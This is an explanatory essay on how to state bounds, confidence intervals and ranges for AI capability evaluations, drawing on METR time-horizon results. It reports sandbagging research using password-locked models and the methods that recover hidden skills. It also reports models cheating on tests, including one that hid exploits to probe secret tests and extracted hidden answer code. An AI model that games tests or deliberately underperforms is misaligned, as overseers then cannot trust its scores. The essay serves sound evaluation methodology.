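Test tasks also tend to have a clear goal, all the necessary files and an automatic grader, whereas someone attacking a real company may face defenders and may not know whether there is a weakness to find. Test scores can therefore overstate real-world performance. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score of 60% on a standardised set of cybersecurity questions predicts similar performance on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set. They also note that scores can understate performance, because a model with more freedom may find approaches that the evaluators did not test. Without evidence about how the tasks compare with real work,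 the score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on real-world performance.

Whether a score is a lower bound therefore depends on the target quantity. The examples below use the invented 46% score under protocol B and ignore sampling error for every target except the first.

| Target quantity (invented example) | Is 46% a lower bound? |
|---|---|
| Success under protocol B on tasks of this kind | No. It is an estimate, and sampling error could make it too high or too low |
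| Best success on such tasks by an attacker who can run protocol B | Yes |
| Best success on such tasks by an attacker who can afford only protocol A | No. The supported figure is protocol A's 38% |
| Best success on such tasks that anyone could reach | Yes, though it may be far too low |
| Success in real attacks | Unknown, unless there is evidence that the tasks resemble them |

An evaluator who writes "at least 46%" without naming the target leaves the reader to guess which row applies.

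### What would support an upper bound?

A developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards usually needs an upper bound on the model's capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no evaluation, however thorough, can establish one. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could always turn a failure into a success.

Misuse is a partial exception, because an evaluator only needs to find what the relevant attackers could get the model to do, rather than everything it can do. If the evaluator is better at elicitation than those attackers and still fails, it is reasonable to argue that they would fail too. The evaluator can gain an advantage by fine-tuning the model or using a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. This advantage disappears if someone steals the weights. It is also much easier to outperform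 an amateur than a well-resourced state. For a model that might act on its own, the skill of human attackers doesn't set the limit, so the evaluator would have to get close to the model's maximum capability.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart set out what an evaluator has to assume to infer that a model lacks a dangerous capability:

- The evaluator has considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
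- A model that fails the test tasks could not succeed at the dangerous task by some other route.
- The elicitation was adequate for the threat in question.

They want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, and they think many of them cannot currently be justified. This seems right for claims about what anyone could ever do with a model, but the third assumption is at least partly testable for a specific attacker.

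A failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, and how weak depends on how good the elicitation is. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a 50% chance of having some skill. If the elicitation would reveal the skill, if present, 90% of the time, a failure lowers that probability to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If it would reveal the skill only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. The evaluator needs to know how often the elicitation works, and the most direct way to find out is to try it on models known to have a hidden skill.

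### Tests on models with known hidden skills

Researchers create such models by training them to withhold a skill unless the prompt contains a password. This is a stand-in for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. The score with the password shows what the model can really do, so researchers can calculate how much of the hidden skill a method recovers without it:

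recovery = (score after elicitation − score while withholding) / (score with password − score while withholding)

If a model scores 25% while withholding, 85% with the password and 70% after elicitation, the recovery is 45/60, or 75%.

Greenblatt and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on programming, mathematics, finding bugs in code, and multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on correct worked answers brought performance close to the true level on everything except finding bugs. A single example was often enough to recover most of the skill when the task required a long answer, but multiple-choice questions required a few hundred.

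*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared more methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills in that benchmark, but steering (adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity) could not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked.

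Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test harder by having one team prepare the models and another investigate them without knowing which were hiding capabilities. In the main exercise, two of the five models underperformed deliberately, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on a hacking test.

Le and colleagues then tried a different form of steering, which they call reference-grafting, on eleven models. They compare the model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it withholds, and take the average difference as a direction v. During a run, they replace the activity h with

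h − (h · v)v + t v

This replaces h's value along that direction with t, the value typical of honest answers. They do this at a few selected layers of the model.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Hidden skill recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | Correct worked answers to similar tasks | 90–103% on eleven models (Le and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | Answers that are often wrong | Partial, and often far below the true level (Greenblatt and colleagues) |
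| Reinforcement learning | A way to score the model's own attempts | Most of it on code tasks if the early attempts were good enough; less on mathematics (Greenblatt and colleagues) |
| Reference-grafting | Access to the model's internals and examples of honest behaviour | 94–101% on the same eleven models (Le and colleagues) |
| Random noise added to the model | Access to the model's internals | 0–3% on the same eleven models (Le and colleagues) |
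| Prompting | Ordinary access | Unreliable (Taylor and colleagues) |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Examples of helpful answers to harmful requests | No improvement (Taylor and colleagues) |

Fine-tuning on correct answers has the best record, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted method. An upper bound that relies on prompting alone is much weaker. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in models after training meant to remove their hazardous biology knowledge. In the model with the most successful removal, the best prompt search raised the test score from 26% to 28%, while the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%, close to the 70% it scored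 before that training.

The demonstrations need to come from tasks on which the model is withholding ability. After Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar on one science question, its score on the hacking test rose by 17 points. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score, because Oak wasn't withholding on those tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning worked poorly when the examples came from an area where the model was not withholding. An evaluator without correct answers for the dangerous task could therefore miss a skill that the model withholds only on that task.

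The results for reference-grafting look equally good, but they depend on information that an evaluator might not have. Le and colleagues had the password, so they had examples of the same model behaving honestly. Even when these examples came from school science questions, they recovered about 90% of the hidden skill on questions about hazardous knowledge. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28%, which may be closer to what an evaluator could expect from an unfamiliar model.

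They also found that, on one small model, accuracy stayed low until the adjustment was about 60% of the way from the withholding value to the honest one, and then rose sharply. If other methods work like this, mild elicitation could produce no gain even when stronger elicitation would recover the skill completely. So an evaluator shouldn't conclude from the lack of gain that the model has no further capability.

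Fine-tuning can fail too. On a model with extra protection against elicitation, neither fine-tuning nor any of the simpler methods that Le and colleagues tried recovered more than 19% of the gap, and reference-grafting made the score slightly worse. With the password, the model's accuracy was within four percentage points of the original, so it still had the skill. On another protected model, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at which answer the model favoured, but 35% when they also required coherent text.

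### When elicitation teaches the model

A fine-tuned score can also overstate the capability that the original model was hiding. Oak's score on the hacking test rose by about 35 points after Taylor and colleagues trained it on one demonstration, but by only 13 points when they gave it the password. Some of the extra gain may have come from fixing ordinary weaknesses. They also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation itself, which pushes the result up. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after training, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

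A score obtained after fine-tuning may be a fair measure of what an attacker with fine-tuning access could achieve, if the evaluator tests on fresh tasks. It is not a lower bound on what someone could get by prompting the original model. A large gain also doesn't show that the model was sandbagging, since one model that was not withholding anything improved by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions.

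It is uncertain how far these results apply to real models. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden skills may depend on context in more complicated ways, and may be harder to bring out, than skills that researchers trained a model to perform and then to withhold. Their tests also did not measure gains from better tools or scaffolds. If a model can do something no human can, nobody can write the correct demonstrations, so the most reliable method is unavailable where an upper bound would be most valuable.

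In the invented example, the highest clean score is 46%, and the developer's threshold is 55%. The model could still reach the threshold, because none of the three protocols included fine-tuning and nobody has checked how much hidden skill they would reveal. The evaluator could make a stronger case that it can't by specifying the kind of attacker, trying everything that attacker could try, and running the same elicitation on a comparable model with a known hidden skill. If the elicitation recovered only half of that skill, a score below 55% would be weak evidence that the model can't reach the threshold.

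## How is a lower bound reported with its sampling error?

In the invented example, the model solved 46 of 100 tasks under protocol B. An evaluator who writes "at least 46%" may mean that elicitation was incomplete, so a larger budget or a better scaffold would probably have raised the score. If the evaluator also wants "at least" to allow for luck, 46% is too high, because the model could have done worse on another hundred tasks of the same kind. Evaluators usually allow for luck by reporting a lower confidence limit, which here is about 38%.

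A single claim can rest on both grounds. If the sample shows that s(B), the long-run success rate under protocol B, is at least 38%, then an attacker who can run B can reach at least 38%. The 38% figure does not correct for the upward bias from picking B because it had the highest clean score of the three protocols.

Testing more tasks would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't show what a better scaffold could do. If the model had solved 460 of 1,000 tasks, the lower limit would be about 43%, and with still more tasks at the same success rate, it would approach 46%. Readers need to know whether "at least" refers to sampling error or to incomplete elicitation, so the evaluator could write: "The model solved 46 of 100 tasks under protocol B (95% lower confidence limit: 38%). Better elicitation would probably raise this rate."

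### The limit for a success rate

Suppose the true success rate is p, and the evaluator draws n tasks at random and allows one attempt at each. The observed rate p̂ varies from sample to sample around p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). When n is large, the variation roughly follows a normal distribution, so only about 5% of samples give a p̂ above

p + 1.645 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The lower limit L is the value of p that puts the observed score exactly on this line:

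p̂ = L + 1.645 √(L(1 − L)/n)

If the true rate were below L, a score as high as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time. For protocol B, p̂ is 0.46 and n is 100. At L = 0.38, the standard deviation is 0.0485. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives 0.080, and 0.38 + 0.080 = 0.46, so the lower limit is 38%.

Squaring the equation and solving for L gives a formula that needs no trial and error:

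L = [p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.645. This is the one-sided form of the Wilson interval (Wilson, 1927). The two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so z is 1.96. A minus sign before the square root gives the lower end, and a plus sign there gives the upper end. For protocol B, the interval runs from about 37% to 56%.

The lower limit alone is the right figure to report when the claim is "at least". A two-sided interval is better when readers will compare models or want to know how high the rate could be. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is a 97.5% lower limit, so calling protocol B's 37% a "95% lower limit" slightly understates its confidence level.

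An evaluator should choose between a two-sided interval and a one-sided limit before seeing the results. In the invented example, the developer's threshold of 55% is inside the two-sided interval but above the one-sided 95% upper limit for the same data, which is about 54%. An evaluator who chose afterwards could therefore report either that the data rule out a 55% success rate under protocol B or that they do not.

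If a report gives twenty independent 95% lower limits, on average about one of them will be too high, and the chance that all twenty are correct is 36%.

### Small samples

The textbook interval for a success rate, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is simpler than Wilson's. It estimates the spread from the observed rate and assumes that this rate roughly follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem justifies that assumption for large samples, but the most realistic capability tests are expensive to build and often have only tens of tasks, so the approximation may be inaccurate.

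If a model fails all ten attempts, the observed success rate is zero, so the textbook formula gives a spread of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, as if ten failures proved that the model could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated sets of results with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with smaller samples.

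An exact limit uses the probabilities of the possible counts directly. If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259

A true success rate of nearly 26% would still produce ten straight failures about one time in twenty. It would take 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

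Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished one of AISI's cyber ranges, a simulated network for testing attacks, in 3 of 10 attempts. If those successes were genuine, they prove that the model can finish the range, and that claim needs no confidence interval. Its success rate is much less certain. The exact one-sided 95% lower limit is about 9%, the success rate at which three or more successes in ten attempts would have a 5% chance.

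The table compares four ways to calculate one-sided 95% limits. The Bayesian method starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, then updates on the results. With S successes in N attempts, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and its 5th percentile is the lower limit.

| Method | 46 of 100, lower limit | 3 of 10, lower limit | 0 of 10, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
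| Textbook formula | 37.8% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Wilson | 38.0% | 12.7% | 21.3% |
| Exact | 37.5% | 8.7% | 25.9% |
| Bayesian | 38.0% | 13.5% | 23.8% |

The choice of formula matters with ten tasks and hardly matters with 100. The textbook formula is cautious for 3 of 10, but for 9 of 10 it gives a lower limit of 74%, when the exact limit is 61%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider exact ones wider than necessary. They tested two-sided intervals on average, with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and their advice is good for that use. But a claim that a success rate is "at least" some value, based on a handful of attempts, needs a method that holds whatever the true rate is. If Mythos Preview's true rate on the range were 12.6%, it would still succeed three or more times in about 12% of sets of ten attempts. The Wilson lower limit would be above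 the true rate in all of those sets, so it would be too high about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. An exact lower limit is too high at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate, so it seems the better choice here.

A lower bound on reliability can be worrying even when it is low. If each attempt at a range had only an 8.7% chance of success, an attacker who made ten independent attempts at that range would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. But all ten of AISI's attempts were at a single range, so they give some evidence about how often the model would finish that range and very little about how many other networks it could break into.

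### Related tasks and repeated attempts

Ten attempts at one task are much less informative than single attempts at ten different tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why by splitting the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (V + W/K)/n

V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between tasks. W is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task, K is the number of attempts per task, and n is the number of tasks. More attempts per task reduce only the term that contains W.

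In Miller's example, the chances of success on the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error (the standard deviation of the score across repeated samples) is 5 percentage points. Four attempts per task would reduce it to 3.5 points, while using the same 400 attempts on 400 different tasks would reduce it to 2.5 points. Even unlimited attempts at the original 100 tasks would leave it at 2.9 points, because those tasks might be easier or harder than the rest.

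The gain from repeating tasks can be even smaller. It is zero if the model always solves some tasks and always fails the others, because W is then zero. METR's GPT-5 agent was partly like this on tasks of around two hours.

A common mistake is to pool all 400 attempts as if they were independent, which would give a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 3.5 and make the lower limit too high. Averaging the attempts at each task first, and then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages, avoids this.

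Different tasks can also be related. A benchmark may ask several questions about the same passage, or include several break-ins that depend on the same trick. A model that finds one of them easy will probably find the others easy too. For such groups, or clusters, Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the standard error calculated as if the questions were independent, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different questions from the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If scores on related questions tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

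Miller calculated both versions on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Standard error ignoring clusters (points) | Clustered standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

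On DROP, the clustered error is three times as large, so the nearly 10,000 questions are about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones. On RACE-H, clustering makes little difference. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, attributes the threefold increase to repeated answers to the same question, but Miller's table covers groups of related questions.

Clustering could matter a good deal in the invented example. Suppose the 100 tasks came in 20 families of five, and the correlation between results in the same family was 0.5. For equal families, Miller's formula multiplies the variance by

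1 + (family size − 1) × correlation

which here is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3. The 100 tasks are then worth about 33 independent ones. Putting 33 into the Wilson formula in place of 100 lowers the limit for protocol B from 38% to about 33%. If every family passed or failed as a block, the sample would be worth only 20 tasks.

This correction can be unreliable when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither the ordinary formula nor the clustered one gave correct coverage in small samples. They prefer a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate and estimates how much those rates vary around the overall rate. Fitting this model takes more work than applying a formula, but is probably worthwhile for a test with a dozen task families.

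### The hierarchical bootstrap

A time horizon comes from a fitted curve, so the formulas for percentages don't apply directly. METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, resampling its results and refitting the curve each time. The bootstrap draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts at each drawn task. The 5th percentile of the resulting horizons is a one-sided 95% lower limit.

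Drawing whole families first accounts for the relation between tasks in the same family. If the model's horizon depends largely on one easy family, some resampled suites will omit that family and others will contain it two or three times, which widens the interval. The method takes a lot of computation; one of its developers at METR puts the total at roughly 300,000 curve fits, most of them for confidence intervals.

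A bootstrap can only resample the observed results, so if a model has failed all ten attempts, every resample contains ten failures and the upper limit is again 0%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, an ordinary bootstrap was as poorly calibrated in small samples as the textbook formula.

The interval also has to suit the comparison being made. When METR moved its evaluations to new software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. A task-by-task comparison found that two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, had scored significantly higher in the old system, even though all five horizons in the new system fell within the earlier confidence intervals. Those intervals allow for a different choice of tasks, which isn't relevant when both systems use the same ones. An evaluator comparing protocols A and B on the same 100 tasks should likewise compare them task by task, because their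 intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference.

### When the test is too easy

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model solves and tasks it fails. Once a model can solve most of the longest tasks, the results give a reasonable lower bound on its horizon but barely constrain the upper bound.

Suppose a suite contained ten 16-hour tasks and nothing longer, and the model solved six of them. With the slope of 0.5 from the earlier worked example, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of solving each task, and a model with a 64-hour horizon would have a 67% chance. The first would solve exactly six about 21% of the time and the second about 23%, so the result barely distinguishes between them. The chance of exactly six is 9% for a 256-hour horizon, slightly higher than the 6% for a 4-hour one. Including shorter tasks narrows the range somewhat,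 but that narrowing depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is a little less than half the estimate, and the upper end is more than five times the estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark, on which the model solves almost every task. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes another METR researcher, David Rein, as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

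Adding longer tasks helps narrow the interval. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, but the upper end of its interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The lower end rose from 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 50 minutes, so the larger suite supported a much stronger lower bound.

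A few months later, even the larger suite was too easy. METR reported that Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The lower confidence limit is 8.5 hours, not 16, so the data are compatible with a true horizon of 10 hours, for example. A one-sided 95% limit would be somewhat above 8.5 hours, because the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% limit.

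METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, because it has too few tasks that long. Mythos Preview's estimate fell in that region, so METR gave the edge of the reliable range instead of a precise figure. Here "at least" reflects a limit of the test, which is a third reason for using the phrase, alongside incomplete elicitation and sampling error. Neither a better scaffold nor more attempts at the same tasks would extend the test's range. A clearer statement would be: "The estimate is above 16 hours, the longest horizon this suite can measure reliably. The 95% confidence interval is 8.5 to 55 hours." The upper bound of 55 hours is less reliable than the lower bound of 8.5, since it depends more on the part of the curve with the least data.

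In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that METR's task suite is too easy to measure Mythos Preview only when the required success rate is 50%. At 80% or 95%, the model would still fail many of the tasks, so the suite could still measure it. This is a fair point about what the suite can detect, but METR's 80% horizon is not an independent check, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. As the developer at METR explains, better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon by changing the slope of the whole curve.

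It would be more direct to report the success rate on tasks of a given length, with a Wilson or exact limit. Claims of high reliability would require many tasks. The same developer estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The exact limit gives nearly the same number, since a model would have to solve 299 independent tasks without a failure to support a success rate of at least 99%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, because a few broken ones would make 99% unreachable for any model.

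### Uncertain human times

METR's bootstrap treats the human time for each task as known, but METR had measured it for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by a modest 14%.

Systematic errors had a larger effect. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size could lower Mythos Preview's lower limit from 8.5 hours to 3.7. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of horizons was less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026) fits more flexible curves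 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and shows that the shape of the curve adds further uncertainty.

The reported lower limit for a time horizon accounts for the choice of tasks and for chance variation between attempts, but not for errors in the human completion times. An evaluator can state this and report how many of the long tasks people have completed.

### METR's update of November 2026

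On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

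*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. Mythos Preview's estimate was "at least 16 hours", the limit of the old test suite. The newer models were measured on a different test, so some of the increase may reflect better models, and some may reflect longer tasks that can measure horizons the old suite could not.

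The estimate of "about a working week" would justify "at least a week" only if the lower confidence limit were a week or more. The longer tasks should tighten the upper end of the intervals, as January's additions did for Opus 4.5, if the models fail enough of them. They may also make human times more uncertain, since few people will spend weeks on a task to be timed.

New tasks can also change the quantity being estimated. After the January update, METR thought its new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. A suite with more open-ended work could produce similar shifts, so reports should always state which version of the suite was used to estimate a lower limit.

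The models did worse on the November tasks that called for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A zero like this rules out more when there are more designs. If the staff had scored 10 independent designs, the model's true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26%, but with 60 the upper limit would be about 5%.

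## When should a report give a range instead?

In the invented example, the model solved 41 of the 100 tasks without cheating under protocol C and passed nine more by cheating. Its score is 41% if the cheating runs count as failures and 50% if they count as successes. Using 1,000 tasks instead of 100 would let the evaluator estimate both percentages more precisely but wouldn't help them choose between the two.

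An evaluator should report a bracketed range when they are unsure which assumption to use, can list the candidates, and could not settle the question with more data of the same kind. The ends of the range are the results under two defensible assumptions or scoring rules, here 41% and 50%, before any allowance for sampling error. If more tasks would settle the question, a confidence interval is enough. If the remaining error can go in only one direction, as when a token budget was too small, a lower bound is better.

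Protocols A and B estimate two different success rates, so their scores, 38% and 46%, aren't the ends of a range for a single rate. An attacker who can run protocol B has no reason to use protocol A, so reporting "38–46%" for that attacker would lower the estimate without justification.

Defining the target quantity sometimes removes the need for a range. Protocol C's score would be 41% if the developer's rule counted only clean solutions and 50% if it counted any pass. A range is necessary when the target depends on something the evaluator did not observe, such as how many of the nine tasks the model would have solved if it had been unable to cheat.

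### What the results establish on their own

Economists call this situation partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind collected would narrow the answer only to a range. Charles Manski, who developed the approach from the late 1980s, starts with the range the data imply without any assumptions about the missing part. He then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range.

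For protocol C, the success rate without cheating is a weighted average:

success without cheating = (1 − m)s + mu

Here m is the share of tasks on which the model cheated (9%), s is its success rate on the other 91 tasks (41/91, or about 45%), and u is the unknown share of the nine tasks that it would have solved honestly. The first term is 41%, and u can be anything from 0 to 1, so the total is between 41% and 50%. The width of the range always equals m.

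Further assumptions narrow the range. If the evaluator concludes from the transcripts that the model cheated mainly when it was stuck, it is reasonable to assume that the model would have done no better on those nine tasks than on the rest. Then u is at most 45%, and the range shrinks to between 41% and 45%. Some evaluators throw out such runs, which here amounts to assuming that u equals s and gives a single figure of 45%.

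Manski warns that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. An evaluator can report the wide range first, then the narrower one along with the extra assumption it requires, so that readers who reject the assumption can still use the wide range.

The evaluator could settle the question by closing the loopholes and running the nine tasks again, which would show directly how the model does when it can't cheat. With only nine tasks, this would probably take less work than arguing about the range.

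### Adding sampling error

The simplest way to allow for sampling error is to extend each end of the range by 1.96 standard errors, as in a 95% confidence interval. Protocol C's standard errors are 4.9 points at the low end and 5.0 at the high end, so the extended range is about 31% to 60%.

This interval is wider than necessary because the true success rate is a single value somewhere in the range. If that value is 41%, an unusually good sample could push the interval's lower limit above it, but the upper limit starts nine points higher and has almost no chance of falling below it. The interval can realistically miss on only one side, so the whole 5% chance of error can be assigned to that side.

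Guido Imbens and Manski published an interval based on this reasoning in 2004. If L and U are the estimated ends of the range, the interval runs from

L − c × SE(L) to U + c × SE(U)

where c is the solution of

Φ(c + (U − L)/SE) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x, and SE is the larger of the two standard errors. If the range has no width, the equation becomes Φ(c) − Φ(−c) = 0.95, and c is the usual 1.96. As the range widens, the first term approaches 1 and c falls towards 1.645, the value for a one-sided limit. c has already fallen to 1.68 when the range is one SE wide.

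For protocol C, the width is 9 points, and dividing it by 5 gives 1.8. With c at 1.65, the equation gives Φ(3.45) − Φ(−1.65), which is 0.9997 − 0.0495, or 0.950. The interval then runs from 41 − 1.65 × 4.9 to 50 + 1.65 × 5.0, or about 33% to 58%.

An evaluator can get a range at least this wide without the equation by using a one-sided 95% lower limit for the low end and a one-sided 95% upper limit for the high end. The Wilson formula also gives 33% and 58% here. Exact limits would be safer with only ten or twenty tasks, since the equation assumes that the estimates are roughly normally distributed.

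With 1,000 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would be about 38% to 53%, and with unlimited tasks it would shrink to the 41% to 50% bracket. The report should give both ranges so that readers can see how much of the width more testing could remove: "41–50%, depending on how cheating runs count; 33–58% after allowing for sampling error at the 95% level."

### The midpoint

Replacing 41–50% with a single figure of 45.5% would be correct only if the model could have solved exactly half of the nine tasks honestly, and the results give no reason to assume a half rather than a tenth. The range also doesn't imply that every value inside it is equally likely.

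The midpoint also depends on the scale. Halfway between 10 and 1,000 hours is 505 hours on a linear scale but 100 hours on a logarithmic one, which people usually use to plot time horizons. An evaluator who thinks the true value is nearer one end of the range should give evidence for that. For example, if the model tried legitimate approaches for a long time on most of the nine tasks and cheated only after those failed, the true value is probably near 41%.

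### When the ends cross

Both ends of protocol C's range come from the same 100 runs, so the high end can't fall below the low end, as it could by chance if the two ends came from separate samples.

In another invented case, reviewers check 100 randomly chosen tasks for cheating and count any cheating run as a failure. To save money, the evaluator scores another 100 tasks automatically, so cheating runs pass. The first sample should give the lower score, but by chance it gives 52% and the second gives 40%.

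Extending each end by 1.645 standard errors gives an interval from about 44% to 48%. This is far too narrow, since neither sample alone could support such precision. If the scores were slightly further apart, the two limits would cross and leave no interval.

Jörg Stoye proposed a solution in 2020. He takes the value that lies the same number of standard errors from both ends, calculates an ordinary 95% interval around it, and reports everything that either interval covers. For independent samples, the standard error of that value is

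√2 × SE(L) × SE(U) / (SE(L) + SE(U))

Here the value is 46% and its standard error is 3.5 points, so its interval runs from 39% to 53%. This interval contains the narrow one, so it is the final result. Stoye's interval can never be empty.

In this invented case, the ends cross by 12 points, about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance could plausibly explain the crossing. A much larger crossing would suggest that an assumption is wrong. For example, the two samples may not have been equally difficult, or the automatic scorer may have rejected correct answers. The evaluator should look for the fault before reporting any interval.

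### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than it had for any other public model in its ReAct scaffold. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three scoring rules, with very different results.

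| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | Published 95% interval | What the figure estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Success by permitted means, given how often this model cheats |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success in the runs where the model did not cheat |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none | Passing the automatic scorer by any means |

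The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, a far bigger difference than between protocol C's 41% and 50%. This is partly because a horizon has no maximum, whereas a success rate cannot go above 100%. A model that solves half of all 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours. With the slope of 0.5 from the earlier worked example, its horizon becomes 36 hours if its success rate on those tasks rises to 60%, and 256 hours if it rises to 80%. Relabelling a modest number of failures on long tasks as successes can therefore add hundreds of hours to the estimate.

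METR's suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so both 71 and 270 hours are extrapolations. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian warn that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI may change beyond the current tasks. For a model near the limit of what the suite can measure, a range for the success rate on tasks of a given length would be more informative than a range for the time horizon.

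### Why discarding runs biases the sample

Discarding the cheating runs, instead of counting them as successes or failures, is neutral only if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks and could succeed honestly on 40 of them. In the first case, it cheats only when it is stuck, on half of the 60 attempts it would otherwise fail. In the second, it cheats on 30% of all attempts, whether or not it could have solved the task.

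| Invented results from 100 attempts | Cheats when stuck | Cheats at random |
|---|---|---|
| Clean successes | 40 | 28 |
| Honest failures | 30 | 42 |
| Cheating runs | 30 | 30 |
| Score if cheating runs count as failures | 40% | 28% |
| Score if the evaluator discards them | 57% | 40% |
| Score if they count as successes | 70% | 58% |

Suppose a model can solve 40% of tasks without cheating, but cheats on some runs. If it cheats at random, discarding the cheating runs gives the correct 40%, while counting them as failures gives 28%. If it cheats when stuck, discarding them gives 57%, while counting them as failures gives the correct 40%. You can't tell from the totals alone which case applies, although the transcripts may help.

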